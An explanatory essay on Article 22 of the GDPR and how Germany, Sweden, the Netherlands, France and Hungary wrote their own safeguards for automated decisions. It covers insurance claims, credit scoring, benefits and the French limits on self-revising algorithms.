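# National safeguards for automated decisions under the GDPR and what they show about fragmented AI oversight

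## What Article 22 of the GDPR requires and what it leaves to national law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data and has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that software takes about people without meaningful human involvement. It also lets each member state authorise such decisions by law, provided the law protects the people affected. Member states have used this freedom differently, and after more than eight years their laws show what happens when many jurisdictions write their own safeguards for the same kind of automated system.

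A loan application shows how the article works. Suppose a person applies on a bank's website, and software combines the answers with a credit score, compares the result with a threshold and sends a refusal within seconds, before any bank employee sees the application. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) contain nearly the same example. The Working Party brought together the EU's data protection authorities, the independent national regulators that now enforce the GDPR. It revised the guidelines in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them on the day the GDPR began to apply, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The guidelines do not bind courts or parliaments, but they set out how the regulators interpret the article.

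### The conditions and the exceptions

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The bank's refusal therefore falls under the article only if it is a decision about an individual, was made by software alone, and has serious enough effects. A decision that meets all three conditions is a solely automated decision.

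It is hard to tell whether there is a decision, and who made it, when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of a woman whom a lender had turned down after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her that its contractual partners made the actual decisions. The court held that the score itself can be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted in Rijo).

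Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but in the Article 29 Working Party's view the bank could not avoid it by paying an employee to click "approve" on whatever the software proposes. A controller (the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed) cannot escape the rule "by fabricating human involvement", and an employee who routinely applies automatic profiles without any real influence on the result does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If a person reviews the software's recommendation and takes other factors into account, the decision is no longer solely automated. The Working Party also wanted controllers to record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in their impact assessment, the documented analysis of a system's risks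 to people that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing begins. The test is sensible but hard for an outsider to apply, because an approval rate close to 100% may mean that nobody is checking or that the software is usually right.

The guidelines count the cancellation of a contract, the denial of a social benefit or a refusal of entry to a country as legal effects. A rejected loan application changes none of the applicant's existing rights, so it falls under "similarly significantly affects" instead. There is little doubt about this, because recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble lists "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example. Decisions about jobs, health services and university admission can also qualify. Most targeted advertising does not, though the Working Party made an exception for cases such as repeatedly showing high-interest loans to people in financial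 difficulty.

Article 22(2) allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Our bank would probably try the contract exception first, and it would have to show that automation is necessary. Under the Article 29 Working Party's strict reading, automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. Volume alone can make it necessary, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot draw up a shortlist by hand. Under all three exceptions, Article 22(4) allows the software to use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law, and in either case only with suitable measures in place.

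### The missing list

If the bank relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to offer the applicant at least human intervention (review by a person with the authority and information to change the decision), a chance to state her point of view, and a way to contest the outcome. If the bank relies on a national law instead, Article 22(2)(b) requires that law to lay down "suitable measures" to safeguard the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. The article does not define these measures or set a minimum for them.

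Two neighbouring countries could both authorise automatic loan refusals but require different safeguards. One might require the bank to give written reasons and have an employee reconsider the case on request. The other might decide that advance notice and the ordinary right to complain to a regulator are enough. Each could argue that its measures are suitable, and the wording of Article 22 does not plainly contradict either.

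Recital 71 would narrow the difference if it were binding, but recitals are not. It calls for safeguards "in any case", so for authorising laws too, and it names human intervention, a chance to express a view, a right to challenge the decision and "an explanation of the decision reached". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*, based much of their argument on the recital's non-binding status. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general, which the bank could give before anyone applies, from the reasons for a particular refusal, which can exist only after the decision. Recital 71 is the only place in the GDPR that expressly mentions the second kind of explanation. On their reading, the binding articles gave people a more limited right to be informed about the system.

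The regulators tried to fill the gap by interpretation. The Article 29 Working Party noted that an authorising law must contain appropriate safeguards, and wrote that these should include at least the three protections listed in Article 22(3). This is advice that a parliament could disregard. The Irish Data Protection Commission uses looser wording in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, where it tells the public that the measures "may include" human intervention, without distinguishing between the exceptions.

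Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, makes a respectable case for leaving the list open, arguing that no fixed set of rights suits every system. For example, if software that selects cases for tax-fraud checks explained its choices, people could learn to evade it. Independent oversight might protect taxpayers better. He therefore reads Article 22 as a duty to build protection into each system's design after weighing all the interests at stake. The argument works well for fraud detection but is much weaker for a loan refusal, where a person who does not know the reasons has little to contest. It also depends on someone weighing those interests, and for laws that authorise automated decisions, that is the national legislature.

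### Directive, regulation and opening clause

National legislatures' role here is slightly odd, because the EU chose a regulation partly to avoid it. A regulation applies directly and with the same wording in every member state, whereas a directive binds member states to a result and leaves them to write the national law that achieves it.

Article 15 of the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, contained an earlier version of the rule on automated decisions, which member states wrote into their own law in different ways. According to *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022), Austria, Belgium, Germany and Finland introduced a general prohibition. The United Kingdom, then a member state, gave people a right to object, and Italy prohibited some automated decisions and gave people a right to object to others.

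Article 22(1) of the GDPR replaced all of these with a single text, but Article 22(2)(b) allows some national variation again. It is an opening clause, a provision that lets member states add to an EU regulation or derogate from it. The GDPR has many opening clauses, some with narrow limits. Article 8, for instance, lets states lower the age at which children can consent to online services on their own from 16, but not below 13. Article 22(2)(b) has no numerical limit and no closed list of purposes. Recital 71 mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion and ensuring the security and reliability of a service, but only as examples.

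### How the gap arose

The rule on automated decisions began in France. Djeffal traces it to a scandal over SAFARI, a government project to link all the data the state held on each citizen through a single identifier. The French data protection law of January 1978 followed. Under Article 2 of that law, courts could not use automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality as a basis for decisions that involved judging that person's behaviour. Administrative bodies and private companies could use such processing for these decisions, but not as the sole basis. The parliamentary report on the bill referred to "crime coefficients" in the United States and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". The legislators' concerns were mostly about the future.

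The European Commission adopted the French formula without exceptions in its first draft of the directive in 1990. The amended draft of 1992, whose text Djeffal reprints, introduced the exception for authorising laws and, with it, the unequal treatment of contracts and laws. A company that refused a person's request for a contract had to have safeguards that included arrangements for the person to defend his point of view, while a law that authorised automated decisions needed only "measures to safeguard the data subject's legitimate interests". The final directive of 1995 kept this difference, but it made the arrangements in contract cases an example of a safeguard rather than a requirement.

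The institutions drafting the GDPR had two opportunities to remove national legislatures' freedom to decide on safeguards, so whatever the negotiators' reasons for leaving it in place, they had a chance to notice it. The Commission's 2012 proposal would have empowered the Commission to specify what suitable measures had to contain for every exception, including laws that authorise automated decisions. The European Parliament's 2014 version also covered those laws, and went further by requiring the measures to include human assessment and an explanation of the decision. Neither provision survived the negotiations. The text that the Council, the body of national governments, settled on in April 2016 applies the list of minimum protections only to the contract and consent exceptions, as the GDPR does today.

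### Prohibition or right

Article 22(1) gives people a "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed about whether that wording forbids such decisions unless an exception applies, or only lets people refuse them.

If Article 22 is a prohibition, the bank needs an exception before it switches the software on, and a regulator can fine it for having none even if no applicant complains. If Article 22 is a right to be invoked, the bank may automate every decision and need only bring in an employee when somebody asks. Djeffal points out that it is tempting to ignore a duty that depends on individuals taking action. A law authorising automated decisions also has a different effect under each reading. Under the first, it gives the bank a permission it would otherwise lack, while under the second, the bank already has permission and the law takes away the applicant's power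 to refuse.

The Article 29 Working Party read Article 22 as a prohibition, and its best argument was the exception for explicit consent. If people only had a right to decline automated decisions, anyone content with one would stay silent, and the exception would be unnecessary. The Working Party also relied on recital 71, which says automated decisions "should be allowed" in certain cases and so implies that they are otherwise not allowed. Most scholars agreed, as did one Austrian and two Dutch courts, though none of the courts explained why.

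Thouvenin and colleagues argue that Article 22 creates a right rather than a prohibition. The article is worded as a right and stands in a chapter on the rights of the data subject. The EU's parallel directive on police data, adopted on the same day, expressly requires states to prohibit such decisions, so the drafters could have worded Article 22 as a prohibition if they had wanted one. The GDPR also obliges controllers to inform people about automated decisions "referred to in Article 22(1)", and a duty to announce something unlawful would be pointless. One reply is that the duty covers only the decisions that an exception permits. Thouvenin and colleagues answer that the provision would then have referred to Article 22(2). They concede, however, that the consent exception is a powerful argument against them, and they blame the whole dispute on poor drafting.

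The CJEU interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition, according to the headnotes in *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. The Commission has since tried to change that reading through a package of GDPR amendments, and the member states agreed their negotiating position on the package in October 2026, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

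### Which regulator handles a case

Suppose the bank has its head office in Dublin and the rejected applicant lives in Madrid. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop procedure, the authority of the company's main EU establishment leads the case. The main establishment is normally the place of central administration, unless another office in the EU decides why and how the company processes data and has the power to carry out those decisions. The applicant can complain to the Spanish authority in her own language, but the Irish authority leads the investigation and drafts the decision. The other authorities concerned then have four weeks to object. If the Irish authority rejects a relevant and reasoned objection, the European Data Protection Board settles the point by a binding vote, which normally requires a two-thirds majority. A case that affects people in only one country can stay with that country's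 authority.

The one-stop shop does not cover public authorities, or private bodies when they process data under a legal obligation or for a task in the public interest. Only the supervisory authority of the state concerned handles those cases. So when a tax office or benefits agency relies on a national law under Article 22(2)(b) to automate its decisions, only its own country's authority supervises it.

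For private companies, the one-stop shop determines which regulator leads but not which country's authorising law applies. Article 22(2)(b) refers to the law "to which the controller is subject", and the GDPR has no general rule for identifying that law when a company operates in several member states. The Dublin bank could therefore have an Irish lead regulator and still face an argument about whether Irish or Spanish law had to authorise the refusal.

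## National laws that permit automated decisions with few added safeguards

Most member states passed a new data protection act around the time the GDPR began to apply, which was the obvious place to use the opening clause in Article 22(2)(b). In *Automated Decision-Making in the EU Member States* (2019), the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri compared how the national laws that implemented the GDPR dealt with the prohibition on automated decisions, the exceptions to it and the safeguards.

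Most of these laws contained no general provision on automated decisions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reports that eight member states specifically address solely automated decisions, as does the United Kingdom, which has left the EU. That would leave 19 of the 27 current members without a specific rule. Among the states that did legislate, some, including France, Hungary and Ireland, added duties to explain or review decisions. Others mainly permitted automated decisions and required few added safeguards.

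Any such count depends on which provisions it includes. The Austrian and Belgian data protection acts each have an article on automated decisions, but it is in the part of the act that covers police and criminal justice and implements the EU's separate directive on police data. These articles do not authorize a bank or a benefits office to make automated decisions.

A state with no general provision on automated decisions may still authorise them elsewhere. Article 22(2)(b) requires an authorising law, but it need not be a data protection act. The permission can be in a tax code, a social security code or, as in Sweden, a statute on administrative procedure. Anyone who reads only the 27 data protection acts will miss such rules.

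Where no law authorises an automated decision, a company must rely on contract or consent and give its customers the three protections in Article 22(3). An authorising law replaces these with whatever safeguards the legislature chose, so customers can have firmer rights on paper in a state without such a law.

### Insurance claims in Germany

Section 37 of Germany's *Federal Data Protection Act* (2017) applies to automated decisions that insurers make while providing services under an insurance contract, mostly decisions on claims.

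The GDPR's contract exception already covers much of this work, but German insurers wanted a national exception as well. *Stellungnahme des Gesamtverbandes der Deutschen Versicherungswirtschaft zum Regierungsentwurf*, a February 2017 comment on the government's bill by the German insurers' association (GDV), explains why. When a driver damages someone else's car, the car's owner claims against the driver's insurer. The contract exception does not apply because the owner has no contract with that insurer. Without a national law, the insurer would need the owner's explicit consent before its software could settle the claim. GDV argued that asking for consent would add a round of correspondence and delay the payment.

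Section 37 allows automated decisions in two situations. The first is when "the request of the data subject was fulfilled", in the translation on DSGVO-Portal's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. The section gives no right to have that decision reviewed. The second is when the insurer applies binding fee rules for medical treatment, as when a health insurer's software checks a doctor's bill against an official fee schedule. The software may refuse part of the claim, but the insurer must then offer the three protections listed in Article 22(3). It must also tell the person about them by the time it notifies her that her claim was not granted in full, according to the translation published by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. This deadline is a small but useful addition because people rarely use rights they don't know they have.

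In both situations the software may use health data, provided the insurer takes specific measures to protect the person's interests. GDV welcomed this and gave the example of a motorist who sends in a scanned bill for outpatient treatment on the day of an accident, with a plausible description of the injury. Software could check the bill and pay it without anyone at the insurer reading it.

### When the answer is yes

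The idea that a favourable decision needs no safeguard is older than section 37. The 1992 draft of the EU's first data protection directive restricted only decisions "adversely affecting" a person, as the texts reprinted by Djeffal show. The final directive of 1995 dropped that phrase but kept a related rule for contracts, under which a company needed suitable measures only if it had not satisfied the person's request. The Commission and the Parliament kept this condition in their drafts of the GDPR, but the Council dropped it from its text, and Article 22 does not contain it. Germany has in effect used the opening clause to bring it back for insurers.

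Scholars disagree about whether Article 22 covers favourable decisions. Djeffal records that some think only a negative decision can "significantly" affect a person, while others see no such limit. The wording supports the second view, at least for decisions with legal effects. Article 22(1) refers to "legal effects" without qualification, whereas the police directive refers to an "adverse legal effect", so the GDPR's drafters could have added "adverse" if they had wanted to exclude favourable decisions.

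GDV instead based its case for the exemption on the rule's purpose. It argued that the rule is meant to protect the claimant, and that an insurer that grants her request has not harmed her interests, so there is no reason to delay her payment. This is persuasive for small, frequent claims, where the claimant wants to be paid quickly and having an employee review a full payment would slow it down without benefiting her.

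It is less persuasive as a general principle, because "fulfilled" compares the decision with what the person asked for, which may be less than she was owed. A car owner who does not know that he can claim for a hire car will ask only for the repair, receive that amount in full and never learn that he was owed more. An approval can also carry bad terms, such as a high interest rate on a loan, and the applicant may then have more to complain about than one who was refused and borrowed elsewhere. Section 37 limits these problems by applying only to insurance services, where people usually request a sum of money and it is fairly easy to see whether the insurer paid it.

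Claims granted only in part are hard to classify. GDV described a car that takes two days to repair after an accident, while its owner claims for a week's car hire. The software pays for the repair at once but cuts the hire bill. If the hire car cost €50 a day, the owner would claim €350 for it and receive €100, which could count as a favourable decision about €100 or an adverse one about €250. Treating any payment as favourable would let insurers avoid the safeguards by paying a token amount, but treating any reduction as adverse would prevent software from completing a claim even when 95% of the bill is undisputed.

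An earlier ministry draft would have let software reduce the owner's invoice as long as the insurer offered safeguards. The government's bill kept that option only for health insurance, and GDV called the result incomprehensible. Because the owner was not the insurer's customer, software could not reduce his invoice at all. If he had been a customer claiming under comprehensive cover, the contract exception would have allowed the reduction, and he would have had the three protections. GDV proposed treating him like a customer, with the same protections, and pointed out that section 6a of the previous German act had already allowed this.

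The proposal from GDV, the insurers' association, was reasonable because it would have extended the safeguards along with the permission. Perhaps the best argument against it is that customers choose their insurer and can leave it, while an injured stranger can do neither, so the law has more reason to require human involvement in the stranger's case. Section 37 as enacted follows the government's bill and, outside the medical fee rules, permits automated decisions only when the person's request is fulfilled.

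An insurer might try to get around the condition by dividing the claim. GDV's comment gives an example close to this, though it presents it as another case that the law ought to allow. The injured motorist's medical bill also includes an examination for a cold, unrelated to the accident. The software automatically pays the rest of the bill, and the motorist has to contact the insurer if she thinks it should pay for the examination too. The insurer could describe this as one fulfilled request and one open item, but to the motorist it is a refusal. If section 37 were read the insurer's way, the word "fulfilled" would exclude almost nothing, because every partial refusal can be described like this. On the more natural reading, the request is the whole claim as submitted. The insurer can then pay the undisputed part at once only if it passes the rest to an employee without waiting for a complaint.

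How much that employee adds is uncertain. Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies expect. He studied public bodies, but a claims handler who confirms proposed cuts all day is in much the same position as an official who confirms risk scores. The German rule gives the injured third party a human check without his asking for it or seeing it, whereas GDV's version would have given him a fast automatic answer and a right to human review. Which protects people better depends on how many would use that right, and nobody in the German debate of 2017 could have known that.

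### Credit scoring in Germany

Until November 2026, section 31 of the German act also allowed a business to use a credit score when deciding whether to enter into a contract with someone, if the score met certain quality conditions. The calculation had to follow a scientifically recognised statistical method and use demonstrably relevant data, and the score could not rest on the person's address alone. The section also set rules on which unpaid debts could count. It gave rejected applicants no right to a human review or to reasons.

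It was never clear that section 31 authorised solely automated decisions under Article 22(2)(b), and the CJEU expressed doubts about its validity in the SCHUFA case. In the previous legislative term, a bill responding to that judgment proposed replacing section 31 with a new section 37a. The replacement eventually came in a different bill, which implemented the EU's new consumer credit directive (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026). Parliament adopted section 37a on 17 April 2026, and it took effect on 20 November. Descriptions of German scoring law in surveys from 2019 are therefore out of date.

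*Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026), an article on the business news site Mittelstand Cafe, reports that under the new section, scores may no longer include age, sex, name, account movements or address data. The section also sets conditions for counting unpaid debts, and people who apply for even a small loan can ask credit agencies for more detail than before. German law on scoring has moved away from the permissive group, though by a different route from the one Article 22(3) suggests. Unlike a right to contest, limits on inputs also protect people who never complain.

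The limits in section 37a have a narrower scope than a first reading suggests. Six days after they took effect, the conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities published its interpretation in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2026). The authorities regard section 37a purely as an additional exception to the prohibition in Article 22(1). It applies directly only to solely automated decisions, and it leaves the exceptions for contract and consent unchanged. It also provides no legal basis for processing the data. That basis has to come from Article 6 of the GDPR, which lists the lawful grounds for processing personal data.

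A German bank that refuses loans automatically is bound by the list of excluded data if it relies on section 37a. If it can show that automation is necessary for the contract, it does not need section 37a, and the list is not binding on it. The same is true of a bank whose employees make the final decision and use the score as one factor among several.

The Datenschutzkonferenz tried to close this gap by interpretation. It described the section as expressing the legislature's policy, which matters a great deal in comparable cases outside Article 22. A bank that relies on legitimate interests under Article 6 to justify its scoring should consider the reasoning behind the lists when it weighs those interests against the applicant's. A bank that relies on a contract or a legal obligation must consider the lists when it assesses whether it needs the data. This is a sensible way to preserve the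 policy, but a bank can dispute how much weight the lists deserve in a balancing exercise, which it could not do if they were a ban.

The authorities had little room to go further. National law may create an exception under Article 22(2)(b), but in their view a provision that also set out when processing particular data is lawful would conflict with EU law. The opening clause therefore limits strict national safeguards as well as permitting weak ones. A motion in the Bavarian state parliament, Bayerischer Landtag's *§ 37a Bundesdatenschutzgesetz*, already calls for an early evaluation of the new section, including the duties to inform people.

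### Public authorities in Germany and Sweden

German public bodies work under separate rules. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated administrative act, such as a permit or a demand for payment, only if another legal provision permits automation for that kind of decision. AlgorithmWatch's *Atlas der Automatisierung* also describes this requirement. In addition, the authority must have no discretion and no margin of judgment in applying the legal terms. Software could therefore calculate a fee from a fixed table, but it could not decide whether an applicant is "reliable" enough to run a restaurant or whether to waive a penalty because of hardship.

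The person affected has the ordinary rights of administrative law, chiefly the right to challenge the decision. For automated procedures, the act also requires the authority to consider relevant facts the person has submitted, even if the automated procedure would not have detected them. The main safeguard is that only decisions without discretion may be automated, a restriction that applies before any decision is made. But a decision fully determined by law can still be wrong if the data are wrong. For example, an authority with no discretion over a benefit will refuse it if the income on file is too high, even when that income belongs to somebody else.

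Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act has neither condition. Section 28, in force since July 2018, allows an authority to take a decision through one official, through several together or automatically. It applies across the public sector and includes decisions that involve discretion, though a more specific law can exclude them. People have the same rights whether a decision is automated or made by an official. In general, the authority must let them comment on important material before it decides against them, give reasons, and tell them how to appeal.

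It is debatable whether these safeguards count as the "suitable measures" that Article 22(2)(b) requires. One advantage of the Swedish approach is that people can know their rights without knowing how the authority reached a decision. They also receive reasons, which the binding list in Article 22(3) does not mention. However, nothing in section 28 specifically addresses automation. An appeal brings in a human, but under Article 22(3) the organisation that made the decision must provide one, which is quicker and less daunting than going to court. Sweden can defend its choice because Article 22(3) does not bind laws that authorise automated decisions, though the Article 29 Working Party would have asked for more.

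### The Dutch exemption for decisions without profiling

Jak and Bastiaans (2018), in *De betekenis van de AVG voor geautomatiseerde besluitvorming door de overheid*, concluded that Article 22 applies to ordinary government decisions. In their view, a formal decision under Dutch administrative law falls under the prohibition if software alone produced it, and the authority then needs a basis in national law.

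Article 40 of the Dutch act implementing the GDPR creates a general exception to the regulation's prohibition on automated decisions. It covers decisions that do not rest on profiling and are necessary to comply with a legal obligation or carry out a task in the public interest. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely behaviour. An agency that scores parents on how likely they are to make a false claim is profiling them, but one that calculates child benefit from the number and ages of the children is not. Most users of the exception are public bodies, but a company can also rely on it to meet a legal obligation.

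It is sensible to distinguish a calculation from a few fixed facts from a prediction about a person. The calculation is easy to check, and a person who thinks it is wrong can usually say which fact is wrong, while a prediction gives her much less to work with. The Dutch legislature drew this distinction itself. Article 22(1) covers automated decisions "including profiling", and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages' *Automatisierte Entscheidungen im Einzelfall und Profiling* (2019) accordingly treated profiling as part of automated decision-making, not as a separate category with its own rules.

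Much then depends on what counts as profiling. This has been a problem for the Dutch tax administration and its benefits office, which both use software to select cases for closer checks. According to a Dutch study, *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, parliament assumed when it passed the implementing act that such selection was not always profiling or automated decision-making. In recent years the two organisations have had to ask whether their selection tools need a specific legal basis. Article 40 does not cover tools that make profile-based decisions within the meaning of Article 22.

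The article's second paragraph requires the controller to take suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests, which repeats the GDPR's wording. The third paragraph confirms that the three protections listed in Article 22(3) are enough for private controllers. There is no such list for public bodies, but people affected by their decisions can use the general objection procedure, in which the authority reconsiders the case.

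This arrangement fits poorly with the text of Article 22(2)(b), which requires the authorising law itself to lay down the safeguards. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), the Dutch data protection authority, insisted on that point in its advice on automated government decisions. It accepted that public bodies cannot in practice do without automation and that automation makes them much more efficient, but said that because the risks are also large, national legislation must contain safeguards against unlawful interference with people's rights and interests. Two Dutch ministers of state, Van Marum and Struycken (2025), discussed the advice in answers to parliament the following July and described Article 22(1) as a prohibition.

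In April 2025, during the debate on a bill to update the implementing act, El Abassi, a member of the lower house, noted in a motion that the data protection authority considered Article 40(2) not concrete or foreseeable enough (*Motie van het lid El Abassi*, 2025). The bill became law on 10 June 2026 as the *Verzamelwet gegevensbescherming* (Staatsblad, 2026). It changes many rules, including those on children's consent, health records, auditors and the publication of fines, but Parliament left Article 40 unchanged.

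## National laws that add explanations, review duties or limits on machine learning

France and Finland used the opening clause to write much fuller safeguards than Germany, Sweden or the Netherlands. Both let public authorities decide cases by software alone but restrict the kind of software they may use, and French authorities must also explain how an algorithm processed the individual case. Ireland and the United Kingdom focused on what happens when the person affected by a decision asks for a review.

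Suppose a woman applies for a means-tested benefit and software refuses her because the income on file is above the limit. That figure is a year old, and she has since lost her job. To get the refusal corrected, she needs to find out which income figure the software used and get a person to consider her current income.

### France: a notice and an explanation

French law had restricted automated decisions since 1978. When parliament adapted it to the GDPR in 2018, the government's impact study argued that protecting people's rights did not always require human intervention, and gave the calculation of income tax as an example. The Defender of Rights, the French institution that protects users of public services, recounts this history in *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024). Article 47 of the data protection act now contains the resulting exception for individual administrative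 decisions. The exception matters a good deal for benefits. Lanna's *France* (2026) reports that the family benefit funds use algorithms to calculate allowances, and that the employment agency France Travail uses AI to determine who qualifies for unemployment benefit, how much they receive and for how long.

Article 47 allows a public authority to make a solely automated decision if the software uses no sensitive data, the authority tells the person that an algorithm was involved, and the person can ask for a review that does not rely on the algorithm alone. The authority must also keep enough control over the algorithm to explain to the person, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how it handled their case. Companies that rely on contract or consent have a lighter duty. They must provide the three protections in Article 22(3) of the GDPR and, on request, disclose the rules and main characteristics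 of the processing, except for legally protected secrets.

The details of what public authorities must disclose come from another source, the code on relations between the public and the administration, which parliament amended in 2016. The duty has two steps. The decision itself must state that the authority used an algorithm and that the person can ask for more information. If she asks, the authority must give her four things in an intelligible form:

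- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data it processed and their sources
- the parameters and, where applicable, their weighting, as applied to her situation
- the operations that the software carried out

For the woman with the outdated income figure, the data and their sources are probably enough. She would see last year's income, recognise the mistake and know what evidence to send. The weighting matters more when an authority ranks people. Suppose a city allocates nursery places by giving families ten points per child and five for each year on the waiting list. Every family with at least 40 points is offered a place. A family with two children and three years on the list has 35 points. The city can show this calculation in one line for the family to check.

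The French duty covers explanations of particular decisions, which Wachter and colleagues could find only in the GDPR's non-binding recital 71. It is in one respect wider than Article 22, because it also applies when an official makes the decision with an algorithm's help. It has exceptions for matters such as public security and the investigation of offences. If an authority does not answer a request within a month, its silence counts as a refusal under the Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017). The person can then go to Cada, the commission on access to administrative documents, but its opinions do not bind the authority, so she may need a court order. Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*, regard the right as ineffective in practice.

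### What happens if the notice is missing

A solely automated decision by a French authority is void if it does not state that an algorithm was used. The rapporteur in the Sénat proposed this sanction to encourage authorities to obey the 2016 law, which already required the statement. The government accepted the sanction but limited it to solely automated decisions, although the duty to give notice also covers decisions that officials make with an algorithm's help. It argued in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 10* that the notice could be a substantive safeguard under Article 22 of the GDPR only for solely automated decisions. The sanction has applied since 1 July 2020 (Etalab, 2020).

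Nullity is an unusually strong penalty for a missing sentence, and it gives authorities a good reason to add the sentence to their template letters. Its value to the claimant is less certain. If a court annuls her refusal, the authority has to decide again, and it may well refuse her again unless she has sent in the new income figure. She also has to discover that software made the decision before she can complain that nobody told her. The sanction does not cover the four items, so an authority that discloses its use of an algorithm and then gives a poor explanation has broken the law, but its decision is not void for that reason.

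Authorities with more than 50 full-time staff must also publish the rules behind their main algorithms when they use them for individual decisions. There is no penalty for failing to do so, and the Defender of Rights wants the government to introduce one.

### The Constitutional Council's limit on machine learning

A group of senators challenged the 2018 law before the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which can review French statutes before they take effect. They argued that authorities would give up their power to assess individual situations and, with self-learning algorithms, would not even know which rules had produced a decision. The Council upheld the provision in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), but its reasoning limited what authorities may do.

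The Council answered the senators by reading the law narrowly. In its view, the law allows an authority to assess someone's situation only under rules and criteria that the controller has defined in advance, and does not allow software to apply any rules other than the law in force.

The limit on machine learning comes from the duty to explain. An authority must control its algorithm, and any changes to it, so that it can explain in detail to the person how it applied the algorithm to her. The Council concluded that authorities may not base a decision solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules "without oversight and validation by the data controller", in the Defender of Rights' translation. The government's original bill did not contain the words about explaining in detail. *Amendement n° CL237* (Forteza, 2018), tabled by the National Assembly's rapporteur, added them to clarify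 what it means for an authority to control an algorithm. Without them, the Council would have had a much weaker basis for its conclusion.

The ruling's effect on the most common kind of machine learning is less clear. Suppose the benefits agency trains a model on past applications. If the model keeps adjusting itself as new cases arrive and nobody approves the changes, the agency cannot let it decide alone. But most models do not work like that. The agency could train the model once, test and approve it, and leave it unchanged until the next approved version. Such a model does not revise its own rules while in use, and the agency has validated it.

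The more natural reading is that a fixed and approved model can be lawful, provided the agency can explain its decisions. A ban on everything that learns would have made the words "without oversight and validation" unnecessary. One could still object that the training process found the criteria in the data, so nobody at the agency defined them in advance, and the Council's remark about rules "defined in advance" supports this objection.

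That proviso excludes a lot. The nursery ranking above has two weights, and anyone can see their effect. A neural network may have millions, and a claimant would learn nothing from a list of them. Some tools estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a result, but the legal scholar Winston Maxwell, cited by the Defender of Rights, describes their results as approximations. The Defender also notes that the duty to disclose weights covers decisions that an algorithm only helped to make. On that reading, complex models may be hard to use lawfully even when an official makes the final decision.

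The Council also barred authorities from basing a decision solely on an algorithm if they cannot disclose how it works without revealing a protected secret. The national family benefits fund, for example, uses a model that gives each recipient a risk score to help select people for checks. Cada rejected a request for the model's variables and coefficients because disclosure could help people commit fraud, although it approved the release of variables from models no longer in use. By the Council's reasoning, the agency could not let the secret model stop somebody's benefit without human involvement. It can still use the score to decide whom to investigate, and an official can then stop the benefit based on the findings.

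### The line between full and partial automation

In French law, the ban on sensitive data, the nullity sanction and the rule on secret algorithms apply only to solely automated decisions. An authority can try to avoid them by asking an employee to confirm each result. The Article 29 Working Party would not have accepted a purely formal confirmation, but French law has no detailed test for distinguishing one from real human involvement. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, suggested criteria in 2014, but nobody has put them in place.

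The Defender of Rights proposes two ways to improve the test for whether a decision is fully automated. The first is to set binding criteria for what the official does, at what stage and with what information. The second, which comes from the legal scholar Liane Huttner, depends only on the algorithm's result. If the result is clear, precise and complete enough to be the decision as it stands, the rules for full automation should apply. This seems the better test for a benefit refusal. A result such as "income above limit, claim refused" needs nothing more from an official, and an outsider can see that without knowing how long the official spent on the file. The test would be harder to apply to a risk score of 0.8, because somebody must still decide what to do about it.

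The ban on sensitive data covers health data, including data about disability, which are common in the social sector. A strict reading would therefore prevent authorities from automating many simple benefit decisions. The ban does not cover sex, family status or place of residence, although French law prohibits discrimination on all of these grounds, so a model could treat single mothers worse than others without using any sensitive data. The Defender has asked the European Data Protection Board for clearer guidelines and suggests reconsidering whether the ban suits the risk of discrimination.

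### Hungary's duty to explain methods and criteria

In a 2019 survey, Malgieri grouped Hungary with France because both went beyond the safeguards named in the GDPR. The Hungarian rules are in section 6 of the 2011 act on informational self-determination and freedom of information, which parliament amended in 2018. A statute or EU law must expressly permit the automated decision, and the decision must respect equal treatment. On request, the controller must tell the person what methods and criteria it used and have a human review the result. The controller may not use sensitive data unless a statute allows it.

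Hungary's "methods and criteria" requirement is less demanding than the French list. A Hungarian authority could tell our claimant that its software compares household income with a statutory limit. That would satisfy the wording reasonably well, but she would still not know that the income figure was a year old. A French authority would have to give her the figure and its source.

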